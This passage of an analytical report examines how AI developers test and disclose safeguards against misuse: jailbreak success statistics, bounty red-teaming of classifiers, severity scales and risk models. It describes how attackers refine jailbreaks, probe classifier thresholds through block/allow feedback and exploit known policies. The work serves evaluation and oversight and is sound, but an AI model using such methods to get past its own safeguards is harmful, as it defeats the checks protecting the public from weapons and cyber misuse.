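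Developers face the same difficulty when they claim that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below the Critical level in biology depends on testers failing to get high scores from it, but OpenAI still published the scores they got.

A safeguard that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If each of 1,000 independent attempts to break it has a probability p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if testers see no successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 0.3%, though the true rate may be far lower.

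If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, an attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A safeguard that never failed in 1,000 tests could still have a p of 0.3%. For an attacker who tried 500 times, the probability of at least one success would then be 1 − 0.997^500, or about 78%. To bring the upper bound on that probability below 1%, testers would need about 149,000 attempts without a success.

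Anthropic's September card reports that an automated attacker run by Gray Swan got useful information from Fable 5.1 on none of 100 harmful queries. By the same reasoning, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate is about 3% per query. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Treating each request as an independent attempt would put the bound below 0.05%, but many of the requests were probably steps in the same attempt, so the real number of trials is much smaller.

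Attempts by real attackers aren't independent either. People learn from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. And once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, almost every further request may succeed. In both cases the formula understates the danger.

The formula can also overstate an attacker's chance of success, because some requests are much more likely to work than others. Suppose the 0.3% average comes from three requests in 1,000 that always work and 997 that never do. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 500 times then has a 0.3% chance of success, rather than the 78% the formula gives.

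*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for this variation. It represents the success probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1, and uses 100 samples to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. Developers could use it to estimate how often an attacker who samples many answers will succeed, but not to predict what a person who invents new approaches will find.

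### Combining layers

Developers need to test two safeguard layers together to learn how often the second misses requests that got past the first. They can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, because both layers may miss the same requests.

Two research papers from Anthropic show how a developer can measure layers of safeguards together. One, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), reports a test in which researchers replayed a sample of prompts from human red teaming and added one protection at a time. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding a classifier on the user's input cut the rate to 2%, and a second classifier on the model's output cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because red teamers had changed the meaning of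 many questions while trying to get past the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of different detectors on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This supports mixing different kinds of detectors, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do, but the researchers still had to test the combination to know how well it worked.

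### Deciding what counts as a jailbreak

The success rate of an attack also depends on who or what judges the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One family of translation-based attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the researchers counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate fell to 2.7%.

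The researchers then read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword test had counted these as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal. But no grading method was consistently stricter than the others. The third method, a trained classifier, counted no successes in 150 cases of one attack, while the language-model judge gave that attack a success rate of 37.3%. Without human labels for each answer, the researchers couldn't tell which method was right.

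On one model, an attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 when both had a budget of at most five candidate answers. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without any jailbreak. The main test, which used one answer per request, had produced no successes under any grader. With 100 answers per request, half the requests had at least one success according to the language-model judge, and all of them did according to the keyword test. Llama 2 is old and small, so these rates can't be applied to Astra or Fable 5.1. But the choice of grader and the number of answers per request also affect tests of newer models.

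*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. Comparing OpenAI's 97.3% refusal rate with another company's figure would risk this mistake unless both companies had used the same prompts, attackers and grader.

### Five measures and what they leave out

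No single figure describes a safeguard well, but developers could choose from several useful ones.

| Measure | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by attacker budget | How quickly protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying | The skill of the attacker and whether one success can be reused |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | How much skilled work a broad attack takes | Better tools, and attackers who obtain the jailbreak from someone else |
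| Capability left after a jailbreak | How useful the model still is to the attacker | How hard the jailbreak was to find |
| False-positive rate | How often safeguards obstruct harmless work | How many harmful requests get through |
| Time to detect and ban | How long an attacker can use one account | Harm done before the ban, and the ease of opening another account |

OpenAI plots attack success against attacker budget for Astra, and Anthropic runs a related test. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker may call the protected model up to 400 times while trying to complete a cyberattack in an isolated environment. The attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and a program checks whether it reached its goal. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and reports that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The goal is a concrete result, such as copying data out of the environment,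 so scoring depends less on judgment than it does in a test of chat replies.

Researchers have tried to combine success and effort in one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit for an attack that works at once and less credit for each additional step. This scoring penalizes a jailbreak that takes a long time to find, even if the attacker can then reuse it with little effort.

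*TRACE* (2026) divides the attackers' average budget by their success rate to get the budget needed for one successful jailbreak, then compares it with the budget needed against an undefended model. Suppose attackers average 200 attempts per request against a defended model and succeed on 5% of requests. Each success takes 200 / 0.05, or 4,000 attempts. If they average two attempts per request without the defence and succeed on 80% of requests, each success takes 2.5 attempts, so the defence multiplies the number of attempts needed by 1,600.

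The average number of attempts per successful attack is easy to understand, but it has no finite value when no attack succeeds, so a developer with a strong safeguard could report only a lower bound. The average also doesn't show how much easier attacks become once attackers can reuse one that works. The first success may take thousands of attempts, and the next hundred may take one each.

A developer can measure how much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak by giving the jailbroken model an ordinary exam. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two different jailbreaks. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's ability to answer them. The researchers warn that the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers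 could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic's two papers contain some of the most detailed public results on safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. For the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a report. Participants had to get the prototype to answer ten dangerous questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

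The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. About 183 people actively participated, an average of roughly 26 hours each. A large total can therefore consist of many fairly short efforts and may not show what one determined expert could do in several months.

The prototype was also too strict to deploy, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat website. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers, and it blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for that model. But the human red-teamers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype. The evidence that the later version worked came from automated tests, and that version covered only chemical weapons. The human red-teaming result and the low refusal rate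 therefore come from different versions, and no version was shown to have both.

Two other findings show what such a test can miss. Anthropic had connected the output classifier to the product incorrectly, so some text got through after the classifier had flagged it, and one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A test of the classifier alone wouldn't have found the error. The researchers also concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the automatic grading, which gave high scores to some long answers that weren't especially useful. The measured success rate may therefore have been too high.

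In the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The "exchange classifier" judges each answer together with its request. The two-stage system runs a classifier that needs little compute on everything, then a stronger one on whatever the first flags. The production system replaces the first classifier with a probe.

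| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest discovery rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If discoveries were independent, the 95% interval for that system would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the previous generation's rate. Even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would favour the production system about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests and used the systems to protect different models. The numbers are consistent with an improvement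 but aren't enough to establish one.

The time needed to find a weakness shows a less clear pattern. Red teamers found four jailbreaks for the previous generation that answered all the target questions, taking 27 hours on average. They found only one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found no such jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, though the one lesser vulnerability they did find took only 30 hours.

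The two-stage system shows how much these results depend on the testers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Without that footnote, a reader could have taken the bounty result as evidence that finding one was not feasible.

Researchers in the affected fields probably meet more refusals than the overall rates suggest. A rate of 0.05% means five refusals in 10,000 requests across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous science. In the first paper, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. In the second, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

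### Rating a jailbreak's severity

A simple tally of jailbreaks counts a small lapse the same as a complete collapse of the safeguards. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic said that no agreed framework existed and that one would help companies and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

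The scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
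- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated informational and the assessment stops. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which the assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed an especially dangerous flaw or had no quick fix.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated informational now, because every scanner detects the flaw. Two companies could therefore rate the same jailbreak differently if they made different assumptions about the tools attackers already had.

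The scale also clarifies Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. In the card, Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work and that a trusted tester kept confidential would score zero for how easily attackers could obtain it, so it might fall below the critical level even if it worked on every task.

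The statement rests on about 74 hours of testing of Fable 5.1 by Trajectory Labs, less than the 100 hours it took to find the universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier. The comparison is rough because one test concerned cyberattacks and the other weapons. In four sessions, the testers produced a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results alone. These sessions are hard to rate on any scale because Anthropic's policy allows every answer Fable 5.1 gave in them.

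OpenAI rates jailbreaks by the forbidden help they unlock and how much of its ability the model keeps, but its description of the method doesn't mention the attacker's other tools or how hard the jailbreak is to find. OpenAI could therefore consider a jailbreak severe because the model kept its full ability, while Anthropic might give it a low rating because attackers could already do the same things without the model.

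Both companies want a common standard. Anthropic is developing its draft with partners, and OpenAI said two days before Astra's release that it was working with others in the industry on a shared rating system. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has recommended that the US government set up its own process to collect reports of jailbreaks and assess their severity.

### From attacker effort to risk

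The risk that remains with a safeguard in place depends on how many people would make the effort to break it and what they could do afterwards, so even a reliable estimate of that effort is not enough to measure the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use such an estimate to assess the remaining risk. Its example concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

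The developer has experts write harmful requests representing what such a person would need to ask. Red teamers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each completes over time. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells red teamers when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their totals. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around identity checks and open a new account. This is one way to include bans in the same estimate as classifiers and refusals.

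The developer then calculates how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds one day per answer, it takes 80 days. If the attacker instead spends five days finding a universal jailbreak that works every time, the project takes 25 days. The developer assumes that the attacker is as likely to succeed after 80 days (or 25) with safeguards as after 20 days without them.

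To estimate the annual risk, the developer averages attackers' chance of success over the lengths of time they are likely to persist, then multiplies it by the expected number of attempts and the damage from a successful one. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system to find the risk the system adds. The developer releases the model only if the estimate is below a limit it has already set, and keeps testing after release.

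The example also simulates the sudden failure of a safeguard. With invented but plausible inputs, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have enough time. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month could be far too long if an attacker needed only a few days. This seriously weakens such a promise in cybersecurity, where OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened browser in less than two days of work.

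Many of the inputs would be guesses, such as how many people would attempt such an attack and how long they would persist. The model also assumes that AI changes the risk only by saving time, and that attempts are independent, although attackers may share a jailbreak. Its creators call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend cautious assumptions, but they acknowledge that with too much caution, developers' evaluations may keep raising false alarms.

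Sharma and colleagues made a simpler estimate for their classifiers. They assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long project and otherwise got partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. In their full model, the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker got on long projects by several orders of magnitude. But the researchers assumed that the steps were independent and equally hard, and they present the model only as an illustration.

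Despite these weaknesses, such a model would make a card easier to challenge. OpenAI's hypothesis that attackers need repeated, tailored help is similar to an assumption in the safety case. If OpenAI published how many answers it thinks an attacker needs and how long its safeguards would delay each one, biologists and security researchers could dispute those numbers instead of only the general idea. OpenAI also doesn't disclose the usual time between the first harmful request and a ban.

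### What missing metrics can explain

Developers leave out basic facts about tests they have already run, and the lack of agreed metrics doesn't explain why. Even without an industry standard, OpenAI could state how many requests it used in its biology refusal test and report in the text what share of harmful exchanges its misuse monitor missed. The AI Security Institute has offered a way to organise such evidence since early 2025. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is sufficient. It also suggests publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

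Anthropic's research papers give red-teaming hours, attempts, vulnerabilities and refusal rates for classifiers that protect against biological weapons, which shows that such figures can be published. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card has none for biology. Repeating a test of more than 1,700 hours for every model would be expensive, and the older results may still apply if the safeguards have changed little. In that case, Anthropic could cite them in the card.

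Readers can't rank the companies without an agreed test. OpenAI's adaptive attackers and Anthropic's 400-call attacker have different tasks, information and definitions of success, so a better score on one test doesn't show that a model would do better on the other. Each company can still use its own test to compare successive models if it keeps the test the same or reruns the changed version on older models, as Anthropic did after changing its tasks.

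There isn't much more agreement on capability thresholds than on standards for safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess twelve companies' commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish capability scores against thresholds they set themselves, so the lack of a common standard needn't stop them from doing the same for safeguards.

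## Security as a reason to say less about safeguards

Public descriptions of safeguards also reach the people those safeguards are meant to stop, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for leaving things out. The Astra card describes its safeguards section as a summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report, which has further details "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information attackers could use. OpenAI repeats this statement for dots. It also keeps its three detailed biological scenarios private because they may pose information hazards, meaning that the knowledge itself could help someone cause harm.

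Security justifies omitting a detail only if publishing it would help attackers, they couldn't easily learn it by trying the product, and the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefits of public scrutiny. A developer needs to assess each kind of detail separately, because these conditions apply very differently to a list of unfixed weaknesses than to the number of prompts in a test set.

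Anthropic also redacts its published risk report, and the August edition has a section on the scope of the redactions. In the September card, METR, an independent evaluator, says its assessment drew partly on a source it could not reveal. METR used that source to judge the upper limit of the model's abilities, so this omission concerns capabilities, and METR gives no reason for it.

Google has voluntarily published some of its defensive engineering, including the research on probes for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a white paper on how the company had made Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family so far. The announcement's example is an AI agent that summarises a user's emails, where the attacker is usually someone other than the user. These publications show that Google considers some technical detail safe to release, but not what it withholds.

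### The industry's own guidelines

OpenAI cites "FMF, 2025" when it explains why it withholds the biological scenarios. It is probably referring to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include all three developers, so its paper is a guide to what the companies themselves consider reasonable to publish. It sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers:

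- Public: the research question, general methods, the expertise of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers: fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results.
- Private: specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets.

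OpenAI's treatment of its scenarios closely follows these guidelines. A scenario that specifies a pathogen, an attacker and the steps between them is a fully specified threat model, which the Forum would share only within trusted networks.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote the tiers for tests of what models can do, so they don't directly cover tests of safeguards. A developer that applied them to safeguards anyway would publish a good deal, because the public tier includes general levels of risk before and after safeguards and limits on a study's statistical power. The paper also suggests that developers could publish how many hours they spent bringing out a model's abilities but keep the techniques within trusted networks. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could publish how many hours its four outside red-teaming organisations worked on Astra and withhold descriptions of their attacks.

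The paper also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, partly so that outsiders can review the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the level of risk. OpenAI rates Astra Critical but still gives detailed cyber results in the model's card. The case for outside review also applies to the claim that safeguards are sufficient, because the decision to release a model that has crossed a threshold depends on that claim.

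### Which details would help an attacker

OpenAI's red teaming offers some evidence that inside information helps attackers. OpenAI says access to Astra's chain of thought and the confidential safeguard policies gave its internal testers "a significant advantage" in finding weaknesses and refining jailbreaks. It also says feedback on which stage had blocked an attempt helped the outside organisations probe likely weak points.

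These statements support withholding the policies and the feedback from each stage. But OpenAI doesn't say how large the advantage is, and it has an interest in describing its tests as demanding. The information is also very specific. An attacker who knows why a particular request failed can use that to write the next one, but wouldn't get the same help from learning that a test had 400 prompts.

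Withholding a detail protects a system only to the extent that attackers would struggle to discover it themselves. If someone needs 100 hours to find a jailbreak and spends 20 of them working out what the policy forbids, publishing the policy would save that person at most 20 hours. But attackers who have to learn by trial and error, instead of reading the details in a card, also give OpenAI chances to notice them and restrict or ban their accounts. This is a good reason to withhold even details that attackers could in principle discover.

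The table ranks information about safeguards from least to most useful to an attacker. The order is a judgement, and the details of a particular system could change it.

| Information | Use to an attacker | Current practice | Does security justify withholding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a test set | Almost none | OpenAI gives it for Auto-review but not for its biology refusal test | No |
| Existence of a layer | Little, since many layers reveal themselves when they block something | All three developers name their main layers | No |
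| Aggregate performance | Little, though it may point to a weaker product | OpenAI publishes refusal rates for several models | Rarely |
| General architecture | Some help in planning an attack | Anthropic describes both stages of its cyber safeguard | Sometimes |
| Policy boundaries | Considerable, if they are exact | OpenAI gives examples of restricted work | For the exact rules, but not for broad categories |
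| Decision thresholds | Considerable, if the attacker can also estimate the scores | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives them | Yes |
| Unfixed failures | The most | OpenAI discloses that it found new jailbreaks, but not how they work | Yes, until it fixes them |

Most layers of safeguards are already publicly known to exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sets out safeguards against biological misuse of AI models, based on discussions with experts inside and outside the Forum. An attacker would therefore expect a leading model to have several kinds of protection even if its system card didn't mention them.

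Developers also publish a fair amount about how their safeguards are built. Anthropic explains that a probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation based on its own assessment and the probe's output. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges, versions of those exchanges modified to imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and attacks from automated red teamers. It gave more weight to long agentic tasks because it thinks they enable widespread abuse. Anthropic had already said in the June card for Fable 5 that it was providing more detail on how its cyber safeguards work.

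OpenAI is similarly open about some parts of its system. It describes its second-stage misuse monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model with public weights. It gives examples of laboratory help that the monitor restricts, including troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and improving a method for growing a toxin. It also names a programming interface that its misalignment monitor doesn't cover, though this is probably less useful to someone seeking weapons advice. All these details would help someone plan an attack more than the number of requests in the biology refusal test, which OpenAI leaves out. A developer guided only by security would have published that number and withheld the details.

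Aggregate results do carry some risk, because they can show attackers which model is the easiest target. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models. Yet OpenAI published the very low jailbreak scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. It evidently considered them safe to publish with an explanation of why they were so low.

OpenAI also gives some results for its safeguards in use. To check that they work equally well for dots, OpenAI compared how often they blocked cyber requests in two versions of the software that runs the agent. They blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming work in both. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity with the dots software and 85% with the other version. The model may have refused some of the requests that the safeguards didn't block, so these figures don't measure how often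 it gave harmful help. But OpenAI disclosed that its safeguards missed about one high-risk case in seven, which makes it hard to argue that such rates are too dangerous to publish.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a rule against relying on the secrecy of a system's design. In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher should not need to be secret, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. The modern version is that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

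The rule works because a key is easy to replace and very hard to guess. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. In a well-designed cipher, a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. If someone steals the key, its owner can choose another, and the stolen one won't open new messages.

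Classifiers have nothing quite like a secret key. Their decision threshold is secret, but it contains far less information. If attackers could raise or lower a request's score at will, they could locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within about a thousandth from ten "blocked" or "allowed" responses, since 2^10 is 1,024. Real attackers can't control or see the score so precisely, so they would need more attempts. But they can learn something from each response, whereas a failed guess at a key only rules out that one key.

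A classifier is also harder to replace. Anthropic plans to train new classifiers in response to jailbreaks, which may stop the known attacks. But a new classifier still has to block dangerous requests and let students ask ordinary questions, so its boundary will probably be close to the old one, and much of what an attacker had learned would still be useful. Leaking a description of a classifier could therefore do more lasting damage than leaking one of a good cipher.

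This weakens the case for publishing everything about a classifier. But Kerckhoffs's principle concerns how to design and test a system, so a developer can follow it while keeping the details private. OpenAI does something close to this when it gives its red teamers the confidential policies and lets them attack the safeguards. If the safeguards withstand people who know the policies, publishing the policies would do little harm. If the safeguards fail against them but hold against people who don't know the policies, their strength depends partly on secrecy, and one leak could weaken them.

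OpenAI's results don't show which of these is true of Astra. OpenAI's internal testers had more success than the outside organisations, but the two groups probably differed in more than their access. OpenAI could get a clearer answer by giving two similar teams the same task and time and showing the policies to only one. The difference between their results would measure how much the safeguards depend on secrecy, and OpenAI could publish it without publishing the policies.

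### What computer security can teach

Security researchers have argued for decades about when disclosure helps defenders. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argues that the answer depends partly on how often attackers can try and how much they learn each time. Secrecy is valuable when an attack is likely to happen only once, as with a hidden trap, which works best against someone who has never seen it. Secrecy loses much of its value when attackers can make many attempts, learn from each one and tell others what they found.

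A public chatbot is closer to the second case. Attackers can send many requests and share jailbreaks that work, so details may not stay secret for long. But bans and stricter settings for suspicious accounts make repeated attempts harder. The benefit of secrecy to OpenAI therefore depends on how quickly it detects misuse and how easily a banned person can return, neither of which the Astra card quantifies.

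In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn against applying the norms of computer security directly to AI research. They argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, who can write and distribute a patch, but that a vulnerability in society or human biology may be slow or impossible to fix. On this view, developers have more reason to be cautious about biological weapons than about many cyberattacks, because the harm could be much harder to reverse.

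That distinction can justify keeping pathogen scenarios private. It is a weaker justification for withholding results such as refusal rates, which OpenAI publishes for both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has published similar figures in its classifier research, so it needs another reason to leave them out of a system card.

Scrutiny can reveal that a defence is much weaker than its designers believed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at a single leading conference. Each was meant to stop small changes to an input from fooling a machine-learning model. The researchers completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh, which they could do because the designers had described their defences in enough detail for others to attack them. Without that work, other researchers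 might have kept relying on the flawed defences.

The benefit doesn't always require publishing the defence itself. Reed and colleagues make the more limited argument that detailed reports on evaluations would let more experts suggest improvements to the methods. In an example from the Astra card, OpenAI used the public version of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, and discovered that the benchmark's grader couldn't accurately identify the cause of some failures. OpenAI could find the problem because the grader was public, and it improved the grading and told the benchmark's maintainer. Outsiders can't check the grader in OpenAI's biology refusal test this way unless the company explains how it works, and a faulty grader there could make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

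Private testers can also find some of these errors. They can examine material that would be dangerous to publish, and report what they find to the developer before attackers hear of it. But four organisations chosen by OpenAI are unlikely to think of everything that a large research community would. The developer also decides what these testers see and how much of their work to publish. The security argument is therefore strongest where private experts can do most of the checking, and weakest for basic figures that any statistician could check without learning anything dangerous.

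### How developers handle dangerous capability findings

Capability findings can be hazardous too, but developers have found ways to publish them. OpenAI does not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into or describe the exploits in detail, but it reports that both attacks succeeded and how long they took.

OpenAI takes the same approach with its new Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can break 22 pieces of software of the kinds the company uses internally. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so OpenAI withholds details of the affected software while it works with the maintainers. It still reports that Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, and it divides Astra's successes among three types of software. Readers can see how much the newer model has improved without learning how to attack the software.

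The card also omits details from outside evaluators' results. Irregular found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that lets an attacker change data without logging in. The card describes the type of product and the possible harm, while Irregular reports the flaws privately. SecureBio tested how well models could evade screening, and the card gives Astra's score of 0.728 without the method. It adds that one response was the first to receive full credit on both of SecureBio's criteria, although experts doubted that the response would work in practice.

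OpenAI could likewise report how many jailbreaks it found in Astra, how long the searches took and how many still worked after its fixes, without publishing any prompts.

Safeguard results, unlike these capability results, show attackers which product to attack. OpenAI didn't name the browser that Astra broke, but its safeguard results are about Astra itself. A report that testers found a jailbreak in two hours might encourage attackers to look for another, while a report that they needed 2,000 hours might discourage them. Developers with weak safeguards therefore have a better security reason to stay silent than developers with strong ones. But a developer with weak safeguards should probably fix the weakness or delay the release, because attackers may find it without the card.

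Developers can also deal with this risk by waiting to publish. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they may share specific weaknesses more widely after fixing them, or after a set time such as 12 months. Fixes for jailbreaks are less certain than most software patches, because attackers can adapt an old method. OpenAI tried variations on known cyber jailbreaks against Astra, and they failed. That result is encouraging for the release of older results, but variations that OpenAI didn't try might still work.

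Anthropic has already published a figure on its fix for one known failure. A jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic added a new classifier before the models returned around the start of July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases". Readers learn something about the fix from this figure without learning how the jailbreak works. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic also published the number of attempts and whether the testers changed the technique after each failure. Anthropic could disclose both without describing the technique.

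## Commercial reasons for the difference

A developer has little security reason to withhold the number of requests in a test, but it may have commercial reasons. For example, the figure could worry an investor, or checking it could take staff time before a launch. Companies rarely give such reasons for omissions, so most accounts of their motives are inferred from incentives or timing, though a few rely on statements by a company or its staff.

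"Commercial interest" covers at least four explanations, and each predicts something different about what a card will contain.

| Explanation | What developers should publish | What they should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | High capability scores and flattering safeguard results | Weak results of either kind |
| Trade secrets | Test results | Designs, training data and methods |
| Legal and investor exposure | General warnings | Miss rates and other specific admissions |
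| Launch schedules | Quick automated tests and text from earlier cards | Slow tests by experts, at least on launch day |

### Marketing

A dangerous capability is often also something customers want. A model that can troubleshoot a virus experiment can help a vaccine researcher, and one that finds software flaws can help the people who fix them. Anthropic's post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says that the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic gives this as a reason both for restricting the model and for wanting more scientists to use it.

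The incentive to show off capability is documented. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must file with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company ties its success largely to developing the best frontier models. This incentive may explain why capabilities get more room in the cards, but that is an inference.

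Good safeguards can also help sell a model. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of recklessness, it cited its dangerous-capability tests and its Responsible Scaling Policy in response, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. OpenAI made Astra's resistance to jailbreaks the second of seven points in its launch-day safety overview.

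If safety attracts customers, the marketing explanation predicts that developers will publish their best safeguard results. OpenAI's comparison of Astra's jailbreak refusal rate with its predecessor's much lower rate fits that prediction. Anthropic's sparse account of its biology safeguards fits less well, because the company had impressive figures from its classifier research that a marketing department would presumably have wanted in the card.

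Some customers also want fewer restrictions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute concerned contract terms rather than classifiers, but it shows that a developer can lose a very large customer by limiting how its technology is used.

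### Trade secrets

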